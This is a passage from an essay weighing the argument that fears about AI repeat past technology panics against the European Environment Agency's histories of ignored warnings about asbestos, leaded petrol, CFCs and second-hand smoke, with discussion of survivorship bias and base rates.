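# "Late Lessons from Early Warnings" and the argument that fears of AI repeat past technology panics

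## The argument from past technology panics

The argument from past panics is that fears about artificial intelligence (AI) are probably exaggerated because earlier fears about new technologies were. People use it against warnings about lost jobs and disinformation, and especially against the warning that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, known as existential risk. The argument spread in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT became popular, and people still make it in late 2026.

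The main evidence for the argument that fears of AI repeat past technology panics is the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old press clippings. "Late lessons from early warnings", which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, provides counterexamples. Its case studies cover hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol, where the warnings were right but people did not act on them in time.

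### The Pessimists Archive

Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, created and curates Pessimists Archive. An essay in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, describes its collection of slightly faded newspaper articles about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, with the most breathless lines highlighted in yellow. The Archive's newsletter publishes longer histories, including pieces on the campaigns against beepers, the Sony Walkman and artificial ice. Established businesses attacked artificial ice as unnatural long before anyone made the same complaint about artificial meat.

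Pessimists Archive says it aims to educate people about technophobia and moral panics (waves of public alarm out of proportion to the threat), and calls old fears the "best antidote to fear of the new". The organisations that support it do so "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". The clippings are real, but the theme of the collection is panic, so an article that warned correctly about a dangerous product has no obvious place in it.

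### How the clippings entered the AI debate

*Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023), a guest essay published in the newsletter on 31 March 2023, is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth. It compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted enormous famines. The famines never came. World population rose from three and a half billion to over eight billion, and farming became productive enough to feed it. McKenzie attributes both predictions to an evolved tendency to see doom where there is none, and blames governments' belief in Ehrlich's prediction for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

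Part of McKenzie's case does not depend on history, including the example of Ehrlich. Yudkowsky had likened people fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing a top chess program. McKenzie answers that chess is a bounded game which a program can practise against itself millions of times, and that the real world is not like that.

The essay that made the Archive famous, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), came out in June. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has sparked a moral panic, and that the Archive's history makes the pattern "vividly clear". He granted that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that the existence of a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. He used other grounds to argue against extinction by AI, namely that AI is code which people own and control,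 that it is not alive and so has no goals, and that the people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. In his essay, the history of panics mostly explains why people are frightened and does less to show that they are mistaken.

Andreessen also remarked that this was not even the first panic about AI, and linked to *The Original AI Doomer*, which Anslow had published in Pessimists Archive three days earlier. The article is about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In a speech in late 1959, Wiener warned that machines would come to outwit their masters. He had also predicted mass unemployment, and machines that would do what people asked for rather than what they should have asked for. *The Original AI Doomer* concludes that these predictions did not come true.

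That is too quick. Wiener's warning was conditional: the danger would come nearer if machines grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. For decades they did not get anywhere close to the level Wiener had in mind, and sixty quiet years are evidence about how slowly AI developed, much less about what happens once it has. A reader made roughly this point under the article, adding that a worry so old may be old because it has something to it. (That does not follow either. People have expected the end of the world for a very long time.)

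Later that June, Munk Debates held its *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) before a live audience in Toronto. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. LeCun said that Socrates had opposed writing and the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press. When Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it might design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same of computers fifty years before. He cited the Archive and recalled the old belief that train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. These comparisons were secondary to his main argument. Before the debate, he had told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that making AI safe was an engineering problem like making turbojets safe, which nobody could have done in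 1930, before the turbojet existed.

Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, praised Pessimists Archive for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations". In the same endorsement, which the site displays, Ng wondered whether statements about human extinction would also appear there once the alarm over AI had died down. The joke is a fairly exact description of how the site selects warnings, since it includes them only after they have failed.

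In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the argument without any of these reservations. He treats the alarm over AI as one more panic in a long line, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His evidence is weaker than his claim. One of the failed prophecies he lists is a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people. A pandemic began within months and, by Lewis's own figure, killed 7 million in three years. The pundit overestimated the death toll, but a government that had acted on the warning would have benefited.

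### The panic cycle

In May 2023 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, turned the pattern into a model. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describe four stages:

- Trusting Beginnings. Only inventors and specialists know the tool, and fear stays low until critics raise the alarm.
- Rising Panic. Journalists, threatened industries and politicians repeat the fears, and the wildest claims crowd out the rest, up to a "height of hysteria".
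- Deflating Fears. The public uses the tool and finds that many of the predicted harms do not appear.
- Moving On. The technology becomes ordinary, and the critics turn to the next one.

They trace the cycle through printed books, recorded sound and film. Their clearest example is the British politician Herbert Samuel. As Home Secretary in 1916, he blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he held the same office again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused. They placed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the Rising Panic stage at the time of writing. They advised governments to wait until the last stage before passing any law aimed specifically at it.

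Grady and Castro also answer the objection that this time is different by arguing that people always say so. Their example is Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, who claimed that nobody was upset when bicycles appeared. In fact, newspapers accused bicycles of driving people insane.

The bicycle example is a good reply to Harris. But the cycle has no stage for an alarm that proves correct, so the advice to wait for Moving On is safe only for someone who already knows that the alarm is false. Their own history also fits the diagram imperfectly, because some of what looked like hysteria was a dispute over money. They accept that the composer John Philip Sousa, whose 1906 attack on recorded music they mostly ridicule, had a legitimate complaint about composers' rights. And when the American musicians' union banned its members from making records in 1942, the dispute ended with royalties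 for the musicians.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Anslow has kept adding parallels. In 2025, on the forty-fifth anniversary of Pac-Man, he recalled on Freethink that the US surgeon general had warned that video games could make children violent, and suggested that officials may be repeating the mistake with social media. In October 2026, while mathematicians were arguing over AI's effect on their field, Pessimists Archive revisited the fierce debate that followed a computer-assisted proof in 1976. According to the interviewer McBride in *The only AI fear to take seriously*, Anslow does take one fear about AI seriously.

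Others have continued the argument. *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026), published in February in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, argues that predictions of disaster are wrong and hinder important technology. In September, *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) cited the Archive on SATAN, a 1990s network-security tool that people expected to bring fraud and chaos to financial markets. It did neither because, in Pitcher's words, "it was a controlled tool".

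### Premises, conclusion and a more modest version

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

The word "probably" matters, since one counterexample does not refute a claim about what usually happens. But few of the more careful writers who make this argument claim even that much. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper critical of AI alarm, states that calling a reaction a technopanic "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless". Such writers can defend the view that, before looking at the details of a new alarm, one should ask how often similar alarms have been right and, if they seldom were, start from a low probability.

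The base rate is the share of warnings of a given kind that turn out to be true. To take invented numbers, suppose one past alarm in twenty was correct, so the odds that a new one is correct start at 1 to 19. Suppose also that the specific evidence about AI is ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. Multiplying gives odds of 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%. If one past alarm in four had been correct, the same evidence would give odds of 10 to 3, or about 77%. The base rate therefore makes a large difference, but neither value settles whether the danger is real.

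Human psychology gives the modest version some support. McKenzie appeals to evolution, and Anslow, in conversation with Tracinski in *Luddite Populism*, blames a bias that causes false nostalgia. If people fear harmless new technologies about as often as harmful ones, their fear is almost no evidence of harm, and alarming headlines should persuade nobody. This seems right, and it is the best lesson from the Archive. But someone who ignores the headlines still has to estimate how often new technologies do serious harm, and still has to answer any specific argument about how AI systems behave.

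The argument also depends on which past alarms one counts. A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one, and AI belongs to many such classes. AI looks harmless when compared with the Walkman and the dime novel. But a class of technologies whose own builders feared catastrophe would have to include nuclear weapons, which even Lewis accepts pose a real existential risk. Anslow and Bregman both argue from the track record of forecasts about AI, but they pick different forecasters. Anslow wrote in The Daily Beast in July 2024 that the electoral chaos experts had expected from deepfakes (AI-made fake images and recordings) had not arrived. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that a small group of experts has made wild-sounding predictions about AI for ten years and been right again and again, while those who called it hype kept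 being wrong.

### The survivorship objection

The most common objection to the argument is to the evidence for its first premise. Andreessen and LeCun offer fire, writing, printing, trains and computers as examples. People still use all of them and consider them safe enough. They are on the list because somebody once warned against them and the warning now looks silly.

Some warnings about technology were right, such as the warning that airships were too dangerous for mass passenger travel. People also rightly suspected certain food additives of causing cancer and certain pesticides of harming those exposed to them. These warnings don't make amusing clippings, and the products are easy to forget because they have often gone out of use. In the margin of Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and,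 if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive.

This is selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that someone picked based on how they turned out. More specifically, it is survivorship bias, in which only the cases that passed some test remain in view. If someone goes through a hundred historical warnings and keeps only those that now look foolish, the collection will contain only false alarms, whether five or fifty of the hundred were correct. The argument depends on the base rate, the share of all warnings that were false, and a reader cannot work that out without knowing how many correct warnings were left out.

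The examples therefore support only a narrower premise, that people usually overestimate the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe. This is close to true by definition, and it applies to AI only if AI will also turn out to be safe. Since that is what's in dispute, the argument assumes its conclusion.

Defenders can reply that the sample is not so misleading, because most new technologies are safe. That may be true, but showing it would require counting safe and unsafe cases across all technologies, which a few researchers have tried to do. The claim also fits poorly with the existence of drug regulators and aviation authorities, which governments set up because many products were not safe at first.

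A better reply is that technologies become safe as people fix their faults. Early engines caught fire, and engineers added firewalls and extinguishers until this rarely happened. On this view, the old warnings were useful more than false, and people will deal with AI's faults in the same way. LeCun's turbojets are one example. Another is the Millennium Bug, the computer fault that people feared would crash aircraft at the end of 1999. Pitcher, who worked on it in the British Cabinet Office, writes that nothing of the kind happened "because we were on top of it". But this is a different argument from the first one, and the two are in tension. If people prevented the harm by taking the warning seriously, the case is no reason to take the next warning less seriously. Old clippings cannot show whether AI allows the same trial and error, because that depends on the technology.

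The objection removes a reason for thinking AI safe but gives no reason for thinking it dangerous. Someone could apply the same three steps to a list of airships, carcinogenic additives and withdrawn pesticides and conclude that AI will probably be a disaster, but that argument would be just as bad.

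## The European Environment Agency's record of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency (EEA) supplies environmental information to the European Union and its member states. Its first volume on ignored warnings, *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), contains fourteen case studies of hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including radiation, asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. Poul Harremoës chaired the editorial team. David Gee, who started the project, had earlier visited British asbestos plants as a trade union safety adviser.

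The editors asked each author four questions about their case: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, what that cost and who benefited, and what later decision-makers can learn. The authors were specialists who worked unpaid, and many had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* discloses this involvement in its introduction. These authors knew the evidence very well, but they were also judging disputes in which they had been on one side.

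All fourteen cases in the first volume are what the editors call "false negatives", meaning that a correct warning was available but no timely preventive action followed. The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), adds twenty cases and a chapter on false alarms. Outside experts reviewed the work. Nine of the new cases are health hazards, six concern ecosystems, and five concern newer technologies and trends. In some of these cases, such as mobile phones and brain tumours, nobody had established that the harm was real.

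Both volumes also argue for the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious possible harm. The first appeared while the EU and the United States were quarrelling over genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, and the EEA wanted to show what earlier action could have saved.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades endangering workers. She based this on cases of lung damage that doctors had attributed to the work, and on a government medical inspector's examination of the dust under a microscope, which found "sharp glass-like jagged" particles. Other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, officials ignored these reports, though nobody had refuted them.

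In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said that ten people had been working in the room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but said the disease was now less likely because factories were taking more care over dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles, but that report had little effect either.

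By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada considered asbestos workers too risky to insure. Twelve years later, in 1930, two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, published a study of 363 workers. They found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of those with at least twenty years in the job and in none of those with less than four. The government responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who installed the material, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

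The harm proved worse than Deane had warned. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company had asked him to do the study, and its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is usually fatal within a year. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which appeared about forty years later.

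Britain adopted a full ban on asbestos in 1998 and the EU followed in 1999. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in western Europe over the next 35 years. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands that estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of some 52,600 victims.

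Deane did not foresee all this, because nobody in 1898 suspected cancer. But if the government had reduced the dust to prevent the harm it knew about, there would have been fewer cancers as well as less asbestosis.

Gee and Greenberg identify two mistakes that prolonged the false reassurance about asbestos. They call the first the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear, so workers who were sick in any given year had breathed the dust decades earlier. Factory owners could always reply that conditions had since improved. By the time anyone could test that claim, conditions had changed again, and the owners could repeat it.

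The second is the "pensioners' party fallacy". When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers pointed to the healthy old colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party. This is survivorship bias again, because the guests did not include colleagues who had died. Deane described the same bias in 1898, noting that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive.

Opponents of a ban pointed out that asbestos prevented fires and improved brakes. In 1967 the medical journal The Lancet called it "ludicrous" to outlaw a material that could save more lives than it endangered. The journal badly underestimated the deaths from asbestos and offered little evidence that it was irreplaceable. Some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool instead since the 1940s.

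### Leaded petrol

The first warning about leaded petrol came before drivers could buy it. General Motors needed an additive to stop its new engine from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew of wartime research on the compound as a weapon, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

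Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals, under an agreement that let the additive's maker, the Ethyl Corporation, approve the drafts. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant died within days of each other, and another 35 showed severe symptoms. The first to die had suffered hallucinations and convulsive madness, which alarmed the press. New York State banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau reported that its animal tests had shown no danger to the public.

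The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. In the morning, the industry argued that the dead workers had been careless, that conditions on the street were different from those in factories, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. In the afternoon, public health scientists tried to shift the burden of proof to the industry. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, asked how anyone could control conditions across a whole country when even strict factories had failed to prevent poisoning.

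Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation replied that the lead additive was an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some laboratory animals had died. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, thought that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisonings. A week earlier, he had written privately that he agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

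Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use or longer exposure might change that conclusion. It urged the government to keep investigating, which the Public Health Service never did. For the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors funded all the research on the additive, and most of it went through one toxicologist, Robert Kehoe.

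Kehoe's early studies compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for a cleaner group in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead there too, in the people, their food and their utensils, and took this as further proof that lead was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that the supposedly normal levels were hundreds of times higher than pre-industrial levels.

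The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Europe's phase-out ran from the mid-1980s until about 2005, and nearly every country had stopped using it by 2012. At the peak, American cars released roughly 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes of lead a year. Even low exposure reduces children's cognitive ability and attention. The damage is mostly permanent, and researchers have found no safe level. Children's blood lead fell quickly once leaded petrol was gone.

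The decision to reject the warnings about leaded petrol is harder to excuse because there was an alternative. In 1921 Midgley himself drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30% alcohol, and praised how cleanly the fuel burned. Alcohol was expensive, at an estimated two dollars a gallon if made from farm waste, by Midgley's own figures. But after General Motors had invested in lead, he and his employer denied that any alternative existed.

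### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley later invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and aerosol cans. They were stable and seemed safer than the chemicals they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in the journal Nature that this stability would let CFCs rise intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

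At that point nobody had measured any damage. Industry funded counter-research, hired lobbyists and called the scientists alarmists, according to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026). Some governments acted anyway. According to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the US banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978 (the EEA gives 1977), and a voluntary European agreement to limit production followed in 1979.

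In 1985 Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole, which they had found during an experiment with another purpose. A satellite programme designed to monitor ozone had already detected major losses, but its scientists had set the readings aside as suspect. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to "precautionary measures" against ozone-depleting substances, and they strengthened it in 1990. The treaty has since ended almost 99% of the production and use of these substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully around 2050 to 2060.

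CFCs took thirteen years to go from hypothesis to treaty, which is quick compared with a century for asbestos. But *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together the European Environment Agency's first volume, describes "regulatory neglect" until firm evidence of damage arrived. That description fits Europe better than it fits the United States, which banned CFC aerosols several years before most European countries did.

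Harremoës and colleagues expected the delay to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. But a presentation on the second volume for the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) cites a United Nations estimate that the treaty prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. Ozone is the only one of these four cases in which scientists had a mechanism but no victims to point to when they gave the warning.

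### Second-hand smoke

The tobacco chapter, Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, describes a warning that the industry fought for decades. It concentrates on second-hand smoke, which studies linked to lung cancer in 1981. In 1986 both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences concluded that it caused disease. A large European study published in 1998 estimated that lung cancer risk was 16% higher for non-smokers married to smokers and 17% higher for those exposed at work.

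The tobacco companies had spent the 1950s and 1960s contesting the evidence against smoking itself, and they used the same methods again on passive smoking. In 1978 a polling firm advised their trade association that the long-run "antidote" was medical evidence that passive smoking did no harm. Notes from an industry meeting in London in 1988 describe a plan to recruit scientists around the world, under American lawyers, to "keep the controversy alive". The public learned of such plans mainly because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents in the 1990s.

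Bero reports that reviews have found no consistent difference in quality between industry-funded studies and others, although the industry-funded ones more often reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. A careful reader therefore can't simply discard them as badly done. Tobacco companies' lawyers and executives influenced the results by choosing which questions to fund, including whether stress or diet might explain smokers' illnesses, and by holding back unfavourable findings.

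Some of the industry's criticisms were valid, and the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its draft assessment of second-hand smoke in response to them. The assessment, released in 1992, classed the smoke as a human carcinogen. The industry later defeated it in court on procedural grounds. Smoking bans were still spreading from country to country when Bero's chapter appeared in 2013, more than thirty years after the first cancer studies. A 16% increase in risk is much harder to demonstrate than a tenfold one, which helped the companies present the question as open.

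### The lessons about warnings

The first volume ends with twelve lessons. Several concern the general assessment of technology, such as comparing a product with its alternatives. The ones that bear most directly on how to treat a warning are these:

- Allow for ignorance as well as known risks. Before 1974 no assessment of CFCs could have included ozone loss, because nobody had thought of it. But people did know that the gases were new, long-lived and bound to spread everywhere, and those were reasons for care.
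- Look for harm, and keep looking. Warnings need research and long-term monitoring behind them.
- Listen to people without formal expertise, such as workers and local residents. Murray's patient knew that his colleagues were dying.
- Keep regulators independent of interested parties.
- Avoid "paralysis by analysis", and act when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

The editors repeatedly criticize the error of treating "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". Their clearest example is mad cow disease. British officials cited a lack of evidence that cows passed the disease to their calves, but research on the question began only in 1989, three years after they identified the disease. The research eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

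The rule can be overstated. A clean result is more reassuring when the study was more likely to find harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has an even chance of being harmful, and that a study would detect real harm nine times in ten and never report harm that isn't there. A clean result then lowers the probability of harm from 50% to about 9%. If the study would detect real harm only one time in a hundred, the same result lowers it to 49.7%. Hayhurst's evidence from 27 months of leaded petrol was close to the second case, because the period was very short and he relied on statistics that hadn't been collected for the purpose. The editors accept that continued restrictions are not precautionary once thorough research has shown a concern to be unfounded.

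"Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard of proof than a balance of evidence, so it will produce more false alarms. The first volume's main example makes false alarms look harmless. In 1854 the physician John Snow persuaded the authorities in London to remove the handle of a water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera, thirty years before anyone identified the microbe. If he had been wrong, some people would have had to fetch water from elsewhere, which is a smaller burden than most precautions impose.

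### Ignored warnings in the debate about AI

People who write about AI risk often use these cases, but they draw on other sources and do not appear to cite the Late Lessons reports. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), for example, quotes *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, on how early ozone research predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The paper makes the fairly modest proposal that governments begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks of AI, without waiting to settle every rule about what the technology may do.

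*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar position from the history of consumer products and other policy cases. It recommends more transparency from AI developers even where the causal links to harm are not "fully definitive". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the narrower point that emissions from data centres could harm uninvolved people, just as CFCs from refrigerators harmed people who had no part in making or selling the refrigerators. This is reasonable as a point about pollution, but it doesn't support warnings that AI will escape control.

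Some of the people most worried about AI argue for early action without citing historical cases. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AI systems may show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while they are still too weak to be dangerous. It recommends acting on the signs already visible. By contrast, governments had an unmistakable sign of ozone damage in 1985 and still had time to act on it.

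Scott Alexander's essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten is the most direct reply to the argument from past panics. He was answering an online thread that, in his summary, argued that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. He calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tries several ways to make sense of it.

The coffee story might be meant to prove that warnings can be false, but hardly anyone denies that, so it should change nobody's mind. Or it might be meant to remind readers of many other panics, and so to suggest a rule of thumb. Alexander answers that readers can just as easily recall tobacco, which killed lots of people, and leaded petrol, which poisoned lots of children. Or it might be one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander writes that this would be fair if someone had picked coffee at random from all past worries, but that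 an example someone went looking for provides almost no evidence.

Alexander applies the same test to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. Alexander used to think this was a useful warning against being too sure that superhuman AI is impossible. He now finds it hard to explain why it is a better argument than the one about coffee.

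Alexander offers tobacco and lead as counterexamples, saying that people did not worry enough about them. That could mean that nobody gave a warning, and a danger that nobody warned about has no bearing on how often warnings are right. The EEA's histories show that Henderson and Hamilton were very worried about leaded petrol and said so in public in 1925. They were right, so their case is a proper counterpart to a false alarm about coffee.

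Alexander writes that anyone who wants to use past panics as a rule of thumb has to show that panics are more common than failures to heed a real danger, and that anyone who prefers the opposite rule has to show the reverse. He places that task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and he does not claim that cases of ignored warnings settle the argument.

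## Whether either record is a fair sample of past warnings

A defender of the argument from past panics can reply that the survivorship objection also applies to the Late Lessons reports, because their editors also chose cases by how they turned out. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in the second volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, that every case in the first was a missed warning. On this reasoning, neither the past panics nor the Late Lessons cases can show how often warnings turn out to be right.

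The charge also applies to the search for the first credible warning, which starts from a known disaster and works backwards. After almost any disaster, somebody can find a person who saw it coming. Lucy Deane's remarks on asbestos dust in 1898 stand out now because asbestos later killed so many people. Historians have little reason to look up inspectors who worried about something harmless, so Deane's warning probably looks clearer today than it did to an official with a pile of reports to read.

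The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, makes a similar criticism of Michael Lewis, whose books follow people who predicted what others missed. Lewis chose those people because they turned out to be right. AIER adds that most people who foresee terrible things are "Chicken Littles", but Lewis's choice of subjects is not evidence of how many such people are wrong.

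While preparing the first volume of "Late Lessons from Early Warnings", the European editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged. This counts a little in the editors' favour, although they also judged which examples were suitable.

### What a hand-picked list can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people once gave 100 serious warnings about new technologies. In one version of history, 80 were false and 20 were true. In another, 30 were false and 70 were true. From either history, someone could collect 20 false alarms. They could also collect 14 correct warnings that officials ignored, which is the number of cases in the first Late Lessons volume, as long as officials ignored at least 14 of the true ones. The lists would look the same in both histories, so they give a reader no reason to favour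 one history over the other.

A much smaller random sample would do better. Ten warnings picked at random would include about eight false alarms in the history where most warnings were false, and about three in the one where most were true.

A hand-picked list can still establish a minimum, as Daniel Kokotajlo points out in a comment on *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies have done so. By the same reasoning, fourteen correct warnings set a minimum for the share of all warnings that were correct, but nobody knows how many warnings people gave. The minimum is 14% if they gave 100 and only 0.14% if they gave 10,000.

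The post discusses cases, often cited by people worried about AI, in which a scientist dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. In one, Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before building a reactor. Fermi meant about 10%, which makes the forecast less embarrassing. A commenter objected that small samples can teach a lot, since someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. The post's author agreed, but answered that the jelly baby has to be picked at random, and that the bigger problem was whether the cases were representative.

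### The mirror argument

The opposite of the argument from past panics is to distrust all new technology because one product was disastrous. *Legacy or Liability?*, Robert Reed's case study for students from Oxford University Press, retells the story of a time capsule that the electrical company Westinghouse buried in 1938 for people to open 5,000 years later. It contained the best of the period's chemistry, and the company sealed it with 500 pounds of a compound made from polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). These chemicals damage fertility and development and may cause cancer. The United States banned them in 1979, but they persist in water, animals and people.

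Reed asks whether such cases justify pessimism about new technology in general. He compares this inference to the pessimistic meta-induction in the philosophy of science, the argument that today's theories are probably false because so many successful past theories turned out to be false.

The inference from PCBs fails in the same way as the one from bicycles. PCBs are in the story because they did harm. The capsule also held nylon and tungsten filaments, and nobody calls those a time bomb. The pessimist has a better point about severity, since PCBs show that a product can do irreversible damage before anyone understands it. That is a good reason to test long-lasting chemicals early, even if most chemicals are harmless.

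### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) set out to test the common complaint that precaution leads governments to regulate harmless things. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books. The 2013 chapter gives the full results.

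A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it (for example, with a ban, restriction or warning label), and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale used, which came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The researchers looked for conclusions from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then from national agencies, and read journal articles where neither had reached one.

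| Verdict | Cases | Share (rounded) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | 13% | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | 8% | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

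The case of nitrites shows how a trade-off differs from a false alarm. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also protect meat from the bacterium that causes botulism. American regulators limited nitrites instead of banning them. In 1978 they ordered producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction that forms the carcinogens. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the carcinogens. Critics still listed the episode among the great unfounded scares.

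Swine flu was the most expensive of the four confirmed cases. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. The outbreak fitted several theories about when epidemics recur, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people had the injection, but the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare neurological disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

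The other three were cheaper mistakes:

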